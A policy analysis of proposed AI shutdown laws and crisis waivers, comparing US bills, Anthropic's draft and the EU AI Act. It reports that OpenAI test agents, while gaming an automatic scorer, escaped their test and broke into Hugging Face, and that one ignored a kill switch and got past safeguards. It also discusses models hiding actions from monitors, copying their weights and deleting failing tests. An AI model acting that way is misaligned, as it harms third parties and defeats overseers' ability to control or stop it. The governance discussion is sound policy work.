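Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop their models, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it after an incident. The bill had cosponsors from both parties by early October, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was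 still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu their caucus chair, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dates from the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees and no later action. On 19 November, Trahan summarized her planned rewrite, which would override only weaker state laws, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found that no revised bill had followed. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is therefore still the best guide to the bill's stop power.

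Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer also released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties, due process and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors were still writing it and asking for comments, so the details may change.

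Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Nobody has introduced the draft. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing another bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

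The Democratic victory in November makes these bills more likely to become law, but they could still fail. Lau and colleagues put the party's new Senate majority at 56 to 44, four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. President Trump could also veto any that passed.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the November report by the experts who advised Governor Newsom, recommends that California have a stop power too. It favours letting the state issue an order first, with review afterwards. The legislature would still have to put the trigger, the appeal and the penalty into a statute. The July text of the FRONTIER Act might not prevent this. It bars new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and a stop order is none of these. A court could still find that a particular state order conflicted with the federal scheme.

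In Britain, a proposed amendment would add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The version the government introduced in November 2025 already let ministers give national security directions to regulated organizations, including large data centres. Ministers could use a power over data centres even if an AI developer refused to cooperate, but switching off a data centre could also cut off its other customers and would not affect a model running abroad.

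The European Commission's power is the only one of these already in force. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can "request" that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This request has been closer to an order since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine a provider that refuses.

The table compares the four instruments with the most detailed terms. The coverage thresholds for Anthropic's draft come from the policy framework that Anthropic published in June and based the draft on.

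| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Very large models from developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the riskiest |
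| **Trigger** | A listed incident has occurred | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A near-term risk on the same scale, from fewer causes | A breach of the act or a serious systemic risk |
| **Evidence** | The secretary's determination | A preliminary determination, then a written finding for a longer order | Enough to persuade a judge | A "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission demands risk reduction |
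| **Who orders** | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | A federal judge | European Commission |
| **Measures** | From suspending one account to full shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Suspending the model | Reducing the risk; restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| **Reporting deadline** | 15 days for the developer | 72 hours for an outside assessor that finds an imminent risk | 72 hours for an outside evaluator that finds an imminent risk | "Without undue delay" for serious incidents |
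| **Court review** | After the order, in a federal appeals court | After a final order, in a federal district court | Before the order | After the decision, in the EU courts |
| **Penalty for defiance** | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | Contempt of court | Up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Harm that has occurred and harm that officials foresee

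The homeland security secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred before issuing an order under the Kill Switch Act. Only one of the bill's four kinds of incident involves measurable harm. It covers conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. The other three are interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability or action from a monitoring system, and loss of control. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but only after one of these incidents had occurred.

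That would leave them no power to act against a model that was obedient but dangerous. Suppose tests showed that a public model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The model would not have resisted its developer or hidden anything, so the secretary would probably have to wait until someone used the weapon and at least 10 people died.

The bill's definition of loss of control, by contrast, is too broad. It covers any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, however minor the consequences. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug arguably meets this definition. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a popular model over a deleted test. But a developer would struggle to predict which of a model's many small failures might lead to an order.

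The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act on a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, even if nothing had gone wrong with the model so far. The potential harm must be large and come from a single incident in one of several categories, including help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of human control. The bill excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, but only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of the same general type. Anthropic argued in June that other companies' models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. That argument alone would probably not have prevented an order under the bill, because it pointed only to other AI models.

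Anthropic's draft uses the same figures for deaths and damage but limits the causes to biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused harm on that scale. This is weaker evidence against the threshold than it might seem, because the draft's threshold is based on the risk of a disaster, and a kind of disaster can be a risk before it has ever happened.

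A past incident is easier to prove than a predicted one because it leaves records that a judge can examine. A hostile official would also find it harder to invent an incident than to exaggerate a danger. But an official who must wait for an incident may be too late to prevent the harm. Congress could allow shutdown orders on both grounds, letting a past incident justify an order immediately and requiring a fuller explanation when officials act on a prediction.

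### Incidents inside a developer's own test

The Hugging Face attack helped prompt the Kill Switch Act, but the bill might not have applied to it. The bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Anadolu Agency likewise describes the attack as a warning that would not necessarily have activated the law.

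The government could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still pursuing the task it had set them. Congress could avoid the dispute by saying that the exclusion ends as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

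The revenue threshold is another obstacle. The bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. On a strict reading, this excludes every new or unreleased model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so the bill could not have covered it before 2027. A court might read the phrase more broadly, to mean a company's whole family of models. The secretary would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and could bring new models under the bill then. Until then, a developer would have a reasonable legal argument that its new model was not covered.

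The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development and internal use and has no revenue threshold for stop orders, so the commerce secretary could halt an internal test. Developers would also have to report more incidents from such tests. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control as a critical safety incident without an exception for tests. California's current law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

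Even so, the FRONTIER Act might not have justified an order against OpenAI in July. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and they came nowhere near killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion in property. Officials could have argued that hundreds of agents capable of breaking into one company might break into a power company next, but they would have been predicting something much worse than they had seen, with very little time to investigate.

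Anthropic's draft bill would bar any other federal agency from suspending a model's "development, deployment or internal use", according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. This implies that the judge could suspend all three, subject to the same high threshold. The EU's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a power to withdraw or recall a model is of little use before the model is released.

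### How much evidence an order needs

Officials will often have to decide whether to order a shutdown based on an alarm that could be false. Suppose a monitoring system detects 90 percent of real emergencies but also sounds an alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases, and that 1 percent of the cases it checks are real emergencies. Out of 10,000 cases, it would sound an alarm in 90 of the 100 emergencies and 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Only 90 of the 585 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 15 percent chance of an emergency.

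Whether a 15 percent chance of an emergency justifies acting depends on the cost of acting. Suppose an emergency would do $1 billion of damage if officials did nothing, and a shutdown would prevent all of it but cost $200 million in lost business and disrupted services. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of an emergency is above 200/1,000, or 20 percent, so the alarm doesn't justify it. A restriction that costs $50 million, such as stopping the model from running code, is worthwhile above 5 percent if it prevents all the damage and above 10 percent if it prevents only half, so the alarm justifies it in either case.

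Officials should therefore restrict the model and look for more evidence. If a second alarm with the same error rates sounded, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, the chance of an emergency would rise to about 77 percent and a shutdown would be justified. Two alarms that relied on the same faulty logs would provide much weaker evidence. The result depends heavily on how common emergencies are. If only one case in 1,000 is a real emergency, the chance of an emergency after a single alarm is less than 2 percent, and officials should not even restrict the model.

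In an ordinary civil case, a court asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. That standard would be too strict if officials had to show that the disaster itself was more likely than not. In the example, a shutdown costing $200 million would prevent an expected $300 million of damage if the chance of disaster were 30 percent, but officials could not order it because the chance is below 50 percent.

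The wording of the trigger can avoid this problem. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to show that a material risk exists, and a 15 percent chance of a disaster could qualify. The Kill Switch Act would require them to determine that an incident has occurred, so a 15 percent chance that one has occurred would presumably not be enough, even for a restriction that would do little harm.

### Restrictions short of a shutdown

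The Kill Switch Act also provides for measures milder than a shutdown. When writing rules for companies, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring them to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version. The companies' graduated plans would apply when there was evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the secretary could issue orders only after an incident. Letting officials order the milder restrictions in response to a credible risk, while reserving a full shutdown for an actual incident, would fit the alarm example better.

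An order under the FRONTIER Act could be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access, or to the time a specified safeguard was missing. The secretary might, for example, prohibit a model from operating on the open internet until its developer installed better monitoring. The order would have to describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Under such a law, officials worried about Fable 5's hacking abilities could have restricted those abilities for everyone, instead of barring foreigners from the whole model.

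Gradual measures are less suitable for a system that is resisting control. If a model is copying its own weights to another company's servers, slowing it down only delays the copy. A partial restriction could also leave it running long enough to find a way around the next restriction. Officials would need authority to order a shutdown without trying lesser measures first, and both House bills would give them that authority.

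Companies would have reasons to argue for the mildest measure available. They would usually understand the model better than the officials, so they could make a weak restriction sound adequate. A clear rule that certain events, such as a second attempt to evade monitoring, trigger a stronger measure would make this harder.

### Orders before and after a court's approval

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would require a judge's decision before a model could be halted. An outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent threat, and the Commerce Department would then present its evidence in court. A company could no longer lose its main product because of one official's telephone call, as Anthropic did in June.

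American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so a shutdown request need not take long once it reaches court. Preparing the evidence may be harder. Officials would have to explain a technical danger to a judge with no specialist staff, perhaps at night or with classified material, while the model continued to run.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have to obey the order first and challenge it afterward. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, so a mistaken order might last as long as an ordinary appeal.

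The FRONTIER Act sets out a longer procedure. The secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The company would then have 10 days to request a hearing inside the department, which would have up to 30 days to decide. The department would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a written finding. Until it was issued, courts could hear only constitutional claims, and the company would have to wait to bring an ordinary challenge.

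A first order under the FRONTIER Act could last up to 45 days, and a developer might lose its main product for that long before any judge considered the evidence. If the secretary let the order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could never bring an ordinary court challenge. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a similar order under the Act could end without a judge ruling on whether it was justified.

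The speed of the later review affects whether an order should come first. Suppose a court needs 12 hours to approve an order, and a dangerous system would do $240 million of damage in that time. Suppose also that a mistaken order costs $10 million a day until someone overturns it. If that takes 45 days, the mistake costs $450 million. Let *q* be the chance that the system is dangerous. If the court always decides correctly, ordering first is better when

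240*q* > 450(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to exceed about 65 percent. If a court reviews the order within three days, a mistake costs only $30 million, and *q* has to exceed about 11 percent. Officials can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence if a court will check it quickly.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes an emergency power for imminent threats that existing standards do not cover, "subject to prompt judicial review". American surveillance law has a comparable rule for emergencies, under which the attorney general can authorize surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI statute could likewise let the commerce secretary stop a model at once and then require the department to go to court. The government would have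 to start the case, whereas both House bills put that burden on the company.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a court order before a shutdown. In June, it faced an order issued without court approval, two days after it published the framework described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October draft keeps some government power to stop a model but gives the decision to a judge. That is a reasonable response to the June order, but it would be poorly suited to an attack by AI agents that does most of its damage in an afternoon.

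### The cost of defying an order

The Kill Switch Act's fine of up to $20 million a day would ruin a small company, but the largest developers could afford it. The table compares the fine with average daily revenue at three illustrative levels. The lowest level is the least a company could earn from a system that the bill covers.

| Annual revenue | Average daily revenue | Daily fine as a share of daily revenue |
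|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | About 1,460 percent |
| $10 billion | $27 million | 73 percent |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 15 percent |

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue earns half of it from one model. Obeying a full shutdown order would cost it about $68 million a day in revenue, over three times the maximum fine. The company would save some money by not running the model, but the fine alone might not persuade it to obey. Homeland Security would also have to give it notice and a chance to be heard before imposing the fine.

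The bill lets the secretary refer a violation to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order. A company that defied the court could be held in contempt. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is half as large, but anyone who wilfully violated an order could face up to 10 years in prison. In the EU, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for the company in the example, equal to 75 days of the American fine. The EU AI Act's better-known maximum of 7 percent applies to banned uses of AI.

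A company is unlikely to defy a shutdown order openly. Anthropic disagreed strongly with the June order but still cut off its users within hours. A company is more likely to comply only in part, for instance by withdrawing a model from customers while its own engineers keep using it. The Kill Switch Act would have officials verify compliance through audits, operating data or inspections. These checks may matter more than the size of the fine.

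### Abuse of the power

A president could use a safety power against a company he disliked. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this worry more plausible, though nobody has shown that the dispute caused the order against Fable 5. The Kill Switch Act offers limited protection. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not have to give the company written reasons. A report to Congress would have to explain the decision, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

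The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms. This power is much broader than the power to stop a rogue model. The secretary could order such suspensions only in response to a covered incident, but the loose definition of loss of control might make it easy to claim that one has occurred. Congress could remove most of the risk of misuse by limiting the provision to users who pose a risk of causing a covered incident.

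Supporters of a stop power can reply that the government already has one through export controls, with fewer safeguards than any of these bills would provide. This argument works only if the new law replaces the existing power. The FRONTIER Act would do so by making its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one against Fable 5 would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground. Officials could still try to give a different reason, such as keeping American technology from a foreign rival. The Kill Switch Act does not make its procedure exclusive, so it would add a second power and leave the first in place.

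Exclusivity also has a drawback. If the Commerce Department misjudged an emergency or its secretary refused to act, another agency with better information could not step in on that ground. Anthropic's draft carries the same risk, and the judge could also refuse.

### False assurance and practical limits

A legal power to shut down a model does not ensure that the shutdown will work. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before people stopped it manually. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, sees such failures as a reason to legislate. He argues in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes control.

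Steinhauser's point is a good reason to require a working switch, but the Kill Switch Act does not itself require companies to practise using it. Homeland Security could require drills when it writes the rules. Without drills, the first full test might take place during an emergency. Drills would not help with model weights that have been published or stolen.

Legislators might also treat a kill switch as a substitute for preventing dangerous systems. Lieu, at least, does not seem to, since he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast.

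TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that shutdown orders could interrupt the work of businesses that depend on AI. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to notify users where practicable, and Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when choosing which graduated measures to require. Moving customers to an earlier version of the model would avoid much of the disruption if that version was still running and did not have the same fault.

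A supporter quoted in Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win more customers. This is plausible when the customer is a bank that wants to be able to stop one faulty agent, but less so when the switch lets the government turn off the bank's supplier. If the commercial benefit were large enough, companies would build the switch without a law requiring it.

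Officials would also have to decide what counts as the same model. A developer could change the weights slightly, give the model a new name and claim that the order no longer applied. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by extending an order to modified versions and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a rival that had independently copied the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Officials would need a separate order for the rival. If the rival was a Chinese company that had already published its model's weights, an American order could do little about the copies.

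## Waivers that loosen a limit in a crisis

The U.S. government can't recall a model whose weights a Chinese company has already published. If officials feared that model, they might want a stronger American one to counter it, even if a fixed limit forbade building one. The United States has no such limit yet, but legislators who write one will have to decide whether anyone may suspend it, and on what evidence.

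### Repairs and defence

The easiest waiver to justify would let a developer retrain a public model to remove a dangerous flaw. The Sanders and Casar pause would forbid such retraining. To get a waiver, the developer should have to show officials the flaw and describe the change. It should also have to test the model before and after, to show that the flaw is gone and no new dangerous ability has appeared.

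Legislators can foresee the need for repairs, so they could permanently exempt them, much as Anthropic exempted safety work from its own 14-day wait. Developers might then describe a general upgrade as a repair. Capping the computation used for a repair, for example at 1 percent of the original training run, would help prevent this. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the cap would be 10^24 operations.

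A cyberattack could also justify a waiver. Suppose attackers are using AI to find flaws in hospital software faster than hospitals can fix them, and a developer has finished a better model that a statute keeps off the market until an audit ends. Because the harm is already happening and the model is finished, a waiver could help the same day. Officials should still have to show that released models are not good enough, which testers could check quickly by trying them and the new model on the same software. In July, for example, Hugging Face found what it needed in a Chinese model that anyone could download.

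The waiver could also cover only named defenders, who would use the model through a hosted service that the developer could switch off. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did something similar on 26 June when he let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, although that arrangement also let him choose a company's customers.

Waiving a training limit would do little to help in such an attack. Training a frontier model takes months, and OpenAI's agents entered and left Hugging Face within three days. An official who cites an ongoing attack as a reason to lift a training limit probably has other reasons too.

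In a pandemic, a new model might be ready in time to help, but it would have to speed up the slowest part of the response. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days, while one that predicted which candidates would fail in trials or helped factories start sooner might have saved months. Anyone asking for a waiver should therefore have to name the stage the model would shorten and estimate by how much. A model this good at biology could also help someone make a new pathogen, which is a reason to confine it to a few laboratories.

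### A rival that pulls ahead

The stakes are highest when a rival state could overtake the United States. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei worried that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have every reason to keep advancing the technology. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants the United States to keep its lead partly because a lead gives companies room to develop models more carefully. On this view, a limit that let China catch up would remove the lead that made the limit feasible. The loss could be permanent if the rival used its systems to build better ones or to disable other countries' defences.

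An official who wants a waiver on this ground should have to show that the rival has, or will soon have, a particular capability that threatens the country, and that the forbidden American system would counter it. The official should also have to show that the limit is what is holding the project back, since a shortage of chips or electricity might do so anyway. Finally, the official should have to show that safer measures would be inadequate. Amodei proposes several, including blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres from China.

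Competition is hard to confine as a ground for a waiver because it never stops. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a statute that allowed a waiver whenever the lead fell below a year would probably allow one from the day it took effect. With a six-month threshold, whether a waiver was allowed would depend on how the lead was measured. By one index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had almost caught up with GPT-6 Astra in November. According to InfoCom, President Trump already cites the risk of China catching up as an argument for milder rules. In the formal models, an escape clause works because crises are rare, and if every year counts as a crisis, officials are as free as they would be with no limit.

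Governments also hide their progress, so rivals tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then, the United States had already expanded its own missile programme. AI models are harder to observe than missiles, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. A developer that wants the waiver may be one of the government's main sources on how good the rival's models are.

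Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would not decide the race. It predicts that China will do best at applying AI, for instance in manufacturing, and describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China tries to catch up on chips, where it is far behind. If this is right, a waiver that let an American company train a larger model would not address China's main advantage.

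How much time a waiver saves also depends on the limit. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day wait would build up over several generations of models, and a late waiver would not recover time already lost. If half the delay had built up when officials acted, the waiver would save at most about 63 days. Waiving a complete ban on training could save far more time, which strengthens the argument for including a waiver but also makes misusing it more dangerous.

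### How other laws allow exceptions

Governments have had to make similar choices about public debt, medicines and nuclear weapons. The table compares four of the clauses they wrote with one from the EU AI Act.

| | Required finding | Who decides | Notice | Scope | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US emergency use authorization** | An emergency; a product that may work, with benefits above its risks and no adequate alternative | The health secretary, then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Published when granted | One product, for stated uses | When the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it |
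| **EU AI Act, Article 46** | Exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life | A national regulator, which the Commission can overrule | Other governments and the Commission learn of it afterwards | One high-risk system in one country | A limited period, while the normal assessment continues |
| **EU general escape clause** | A severe downturn in the eurozone or the whole EU | The Commission and finance ministers | None | All members' budgets | No date set in advance |
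| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X** | "Extraordinary events" that jeopardize a country's supreme interests | The country that wants to leave | Three months, with reasons | The whole treaty | Permanent |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XV** | The same | The country that wants to leave | Six months, with reasons | The whole treaty | Permanent |

### Medicines and high-risk AI systems

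Companies normally have to prove to the FDA that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. In 2004, Congress created an emergency route that lets the FDA authorize an unapproved product for a serious or life-threatening condition once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies doing so. The FDA must find that all the available evidence makes it reasonable to believe the product "may be effective". It must also find that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

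The FDA applied this test badly to hydroxychloroquine and well to vaccines a few months later. On 28 March 2020 it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence consisted mainly of laboratory work and small studies. A large British trial found no benefit, and the FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June. It required much more evidence for vaccines. In October 2020, despite reported objections from the White House, it published a requirement that vaccine trials follow half of their participants for at least two months. Pfizer and BioNTech met that standard with a trial of more than 43,000 people, in which their vaccine was about 95 percent effective, and received authorization on 11 December. Full approval followed in August 2021.

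The statute set the same test for the drug and the vaccine. The vaccine decision was better because the agency had said publicly what evidence it wanted before seeing the results, which made it harder to talk the agency into accepting less. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing the tests that a model must pass before an emergency release.

The emergency route also caused trouble with COVID-19 tests. American hospital laboratories had usually been able to develop their own tests without asking the FDA first. After the health secretary declared an emergency in February 2020, the FDA expected them to obtain an authorization. It relaxed this requirement on 29 February, after weeks in which few Americans could get tested. A legislature that creates a waiver for AI repairs should check that the waiver doesn't replace an easier route developers already have.

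The authorizations also outlasted the crisis. The public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the authorizations rested on a separate declaration, and some vaccines kept their emergency status until August 2025. When the FDA revokes a drug's authorization, doctors can stop prescribing it. A developer can likewise withdraw a hosted model, but revoking permission to publish a model's weights would change little once people had downloaded them.

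Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems normally need a *conformity assessment*, a check that they meet the act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses them. Article 46 lets a national regulator allow a system into use before the assessment is finished. According to Recital 130, the official explanation of the rule, the regulator can do this for reasons of public security or to protect life, health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets.

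Article 46 postpones the formal assessment but not the requirements, because the regulator must conclude that the system meets them. The regulator then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's results, which is a deterrent for police because they would lose whatever they had learned.

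Article 46 lets a regulator put off an assessment of, say, a flood-warning system built on a general-purpose model, but the model's developer must still meet its own duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. A government that wanted a more powerful general-purpose model in a crisis would have to use another provision. If the model were for its armed forces, the government might be able to rely on the act's exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

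### Three years and nine months without budget limits

EU rules normally require governments to keep their deficits below 3 percent of national income and their debts below 60 percent, or to move towards those levels. The EU added a general escape clause in 2011, and the Commission activated it for the first time on 20 March 2020 (European Commission, *Supporting jobs and economy during coronavirus pandemic*). Three days later, finance ministers agreed that the legal condition for using it was met and called for spending that was "timely, temporary and targeted" (EU Reporter, *Finance ministers agree to the use of the general escape clause*, 2020).

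Finance ministers were approving an exception to limits on their own budgets, which would usually invite suspicion, but much of Europe had closed its shops and schools that month, and hardly anyone disputed the downturn. The clause worked as its drafters intended, letting governments borrow heavily to pay wages and support businesses. The eurozone's combined deficit reached about 7 percent of national income in 2020.

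Ending the suspension was harder. In March 2021 the European Commission expected to restore the rules in 2023, and by about the end of 2021 the EU's economy had returned to its pre-crisis size. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, energy prices rose, and in May 2022 the Commission kept the clause active for another year. Economy commissioner Paolo Gentiloni later credited the clause with cushioning both shocks, according to Table.Media's *Brussels announces end to suspension of debt rules* (2023). The suspension ended at the close of 2023, 45 months after it began.

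By then the EU was rewriting the rules, and its officials thought it inappropriate simply to return to the old ones. The new rules took effect in April 2024, and that July the EU opened deficit proceedings against seven countries. So the limits returned, but in a different form. If officials suspended an AI limit for 45 months, developers could train several generations of models in the meantime, and that might be harder to undo than government debt, which a country can at least partly repay.

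In July 2025 the EU made a narrower exception, letting 15 countries exceed their spending limits to rearm against Russia. The extra spending must go to defence, cannot exceed 1.5 percent of national income a year, and is allowed only until the end of 2028. A similar AI waiver, granted because of a rival's strength, might allow one training run of up to twice the legal threshold, in one secured facility, within one year.

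### Leaving an arms treaty

Withdrawal clauses in arms treaties deal most directly with rivals. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but a member can withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. The notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for about eight years. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

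The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would withdraw, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a judge dismissed the case. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later work began on a missile defence site in Alaska.

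President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but reacted mildly, and during the notice period the two countries agreed to cut their deployed warheads. Russia also abandoned another treaty, START II, the day after the withdrawal took effect. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences. The decision would probably have seemed less harmful in 2003 than in 2018.

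Under both treaties, a country decides for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. Notice is therefore the main safeguard, and it suits missile programmes, which take years, better than it suits AI. If a statute required three months' notice before officials could suspend Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, the wait would be over before the suspension began. However, three months would be a small part of a multi-year ban on training, and would give Congress and other countries time to object.

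### Limits that depend on rivals

A legislature could reduce the need for waivers by making a limit reciprocal, so that it binds American companies only while rivals accept the same one. Some company frameworks already contain similar clauses. In the laboratory example, the loss was 8 from pausing alone and 2 from pausing together, and a reciprocal limit between countries is meant to achieve the smaller loss. Its drafters would have to decide whether the limit applies by default. If it started only after the president certified that China had accepted an equal one, a president who disliked it could block it by not certifying. If it applied until someone proved a Chinese breach, American companies might be bound alone for years.

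Either version needs a way to check what the rival is doing. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over whether anyone has crossed a threshold can block joint action, and that nobody can reliably confirm this even for the thresholds that developers publish today. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the British research institute Chatham House, concludes that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. It also finds little reason for the United States to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Inspectors could learn something without seeing a model, for example by counting advanced chips or using chips that report their location, but these methods would not reveal a better algorithm that needed fewer chips.

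Poor verification can end an agreement that both sides are keeping. Suppose each country has a 10 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and suspends its own limit when it does. The agreement then has an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of surviving one year and about a 35 percent chance (0.81⁵) of surviving five. If each country had to confirm a breach through a second, independent source with the same error rate, its yearly chance of a false alarm would fall to 1 percent, and the agreement would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting five years. Requiring two sources would also make real cheating harder to prove, because if each source detected 80 percent of breaches, both together would confirm only 64 percent.

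Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. These aims conflict somewhat, because China has less reason to accept a limit that would preserve an American lead. But if China could not catch up quickly, it might also see more value in a deal that slowed the United States.

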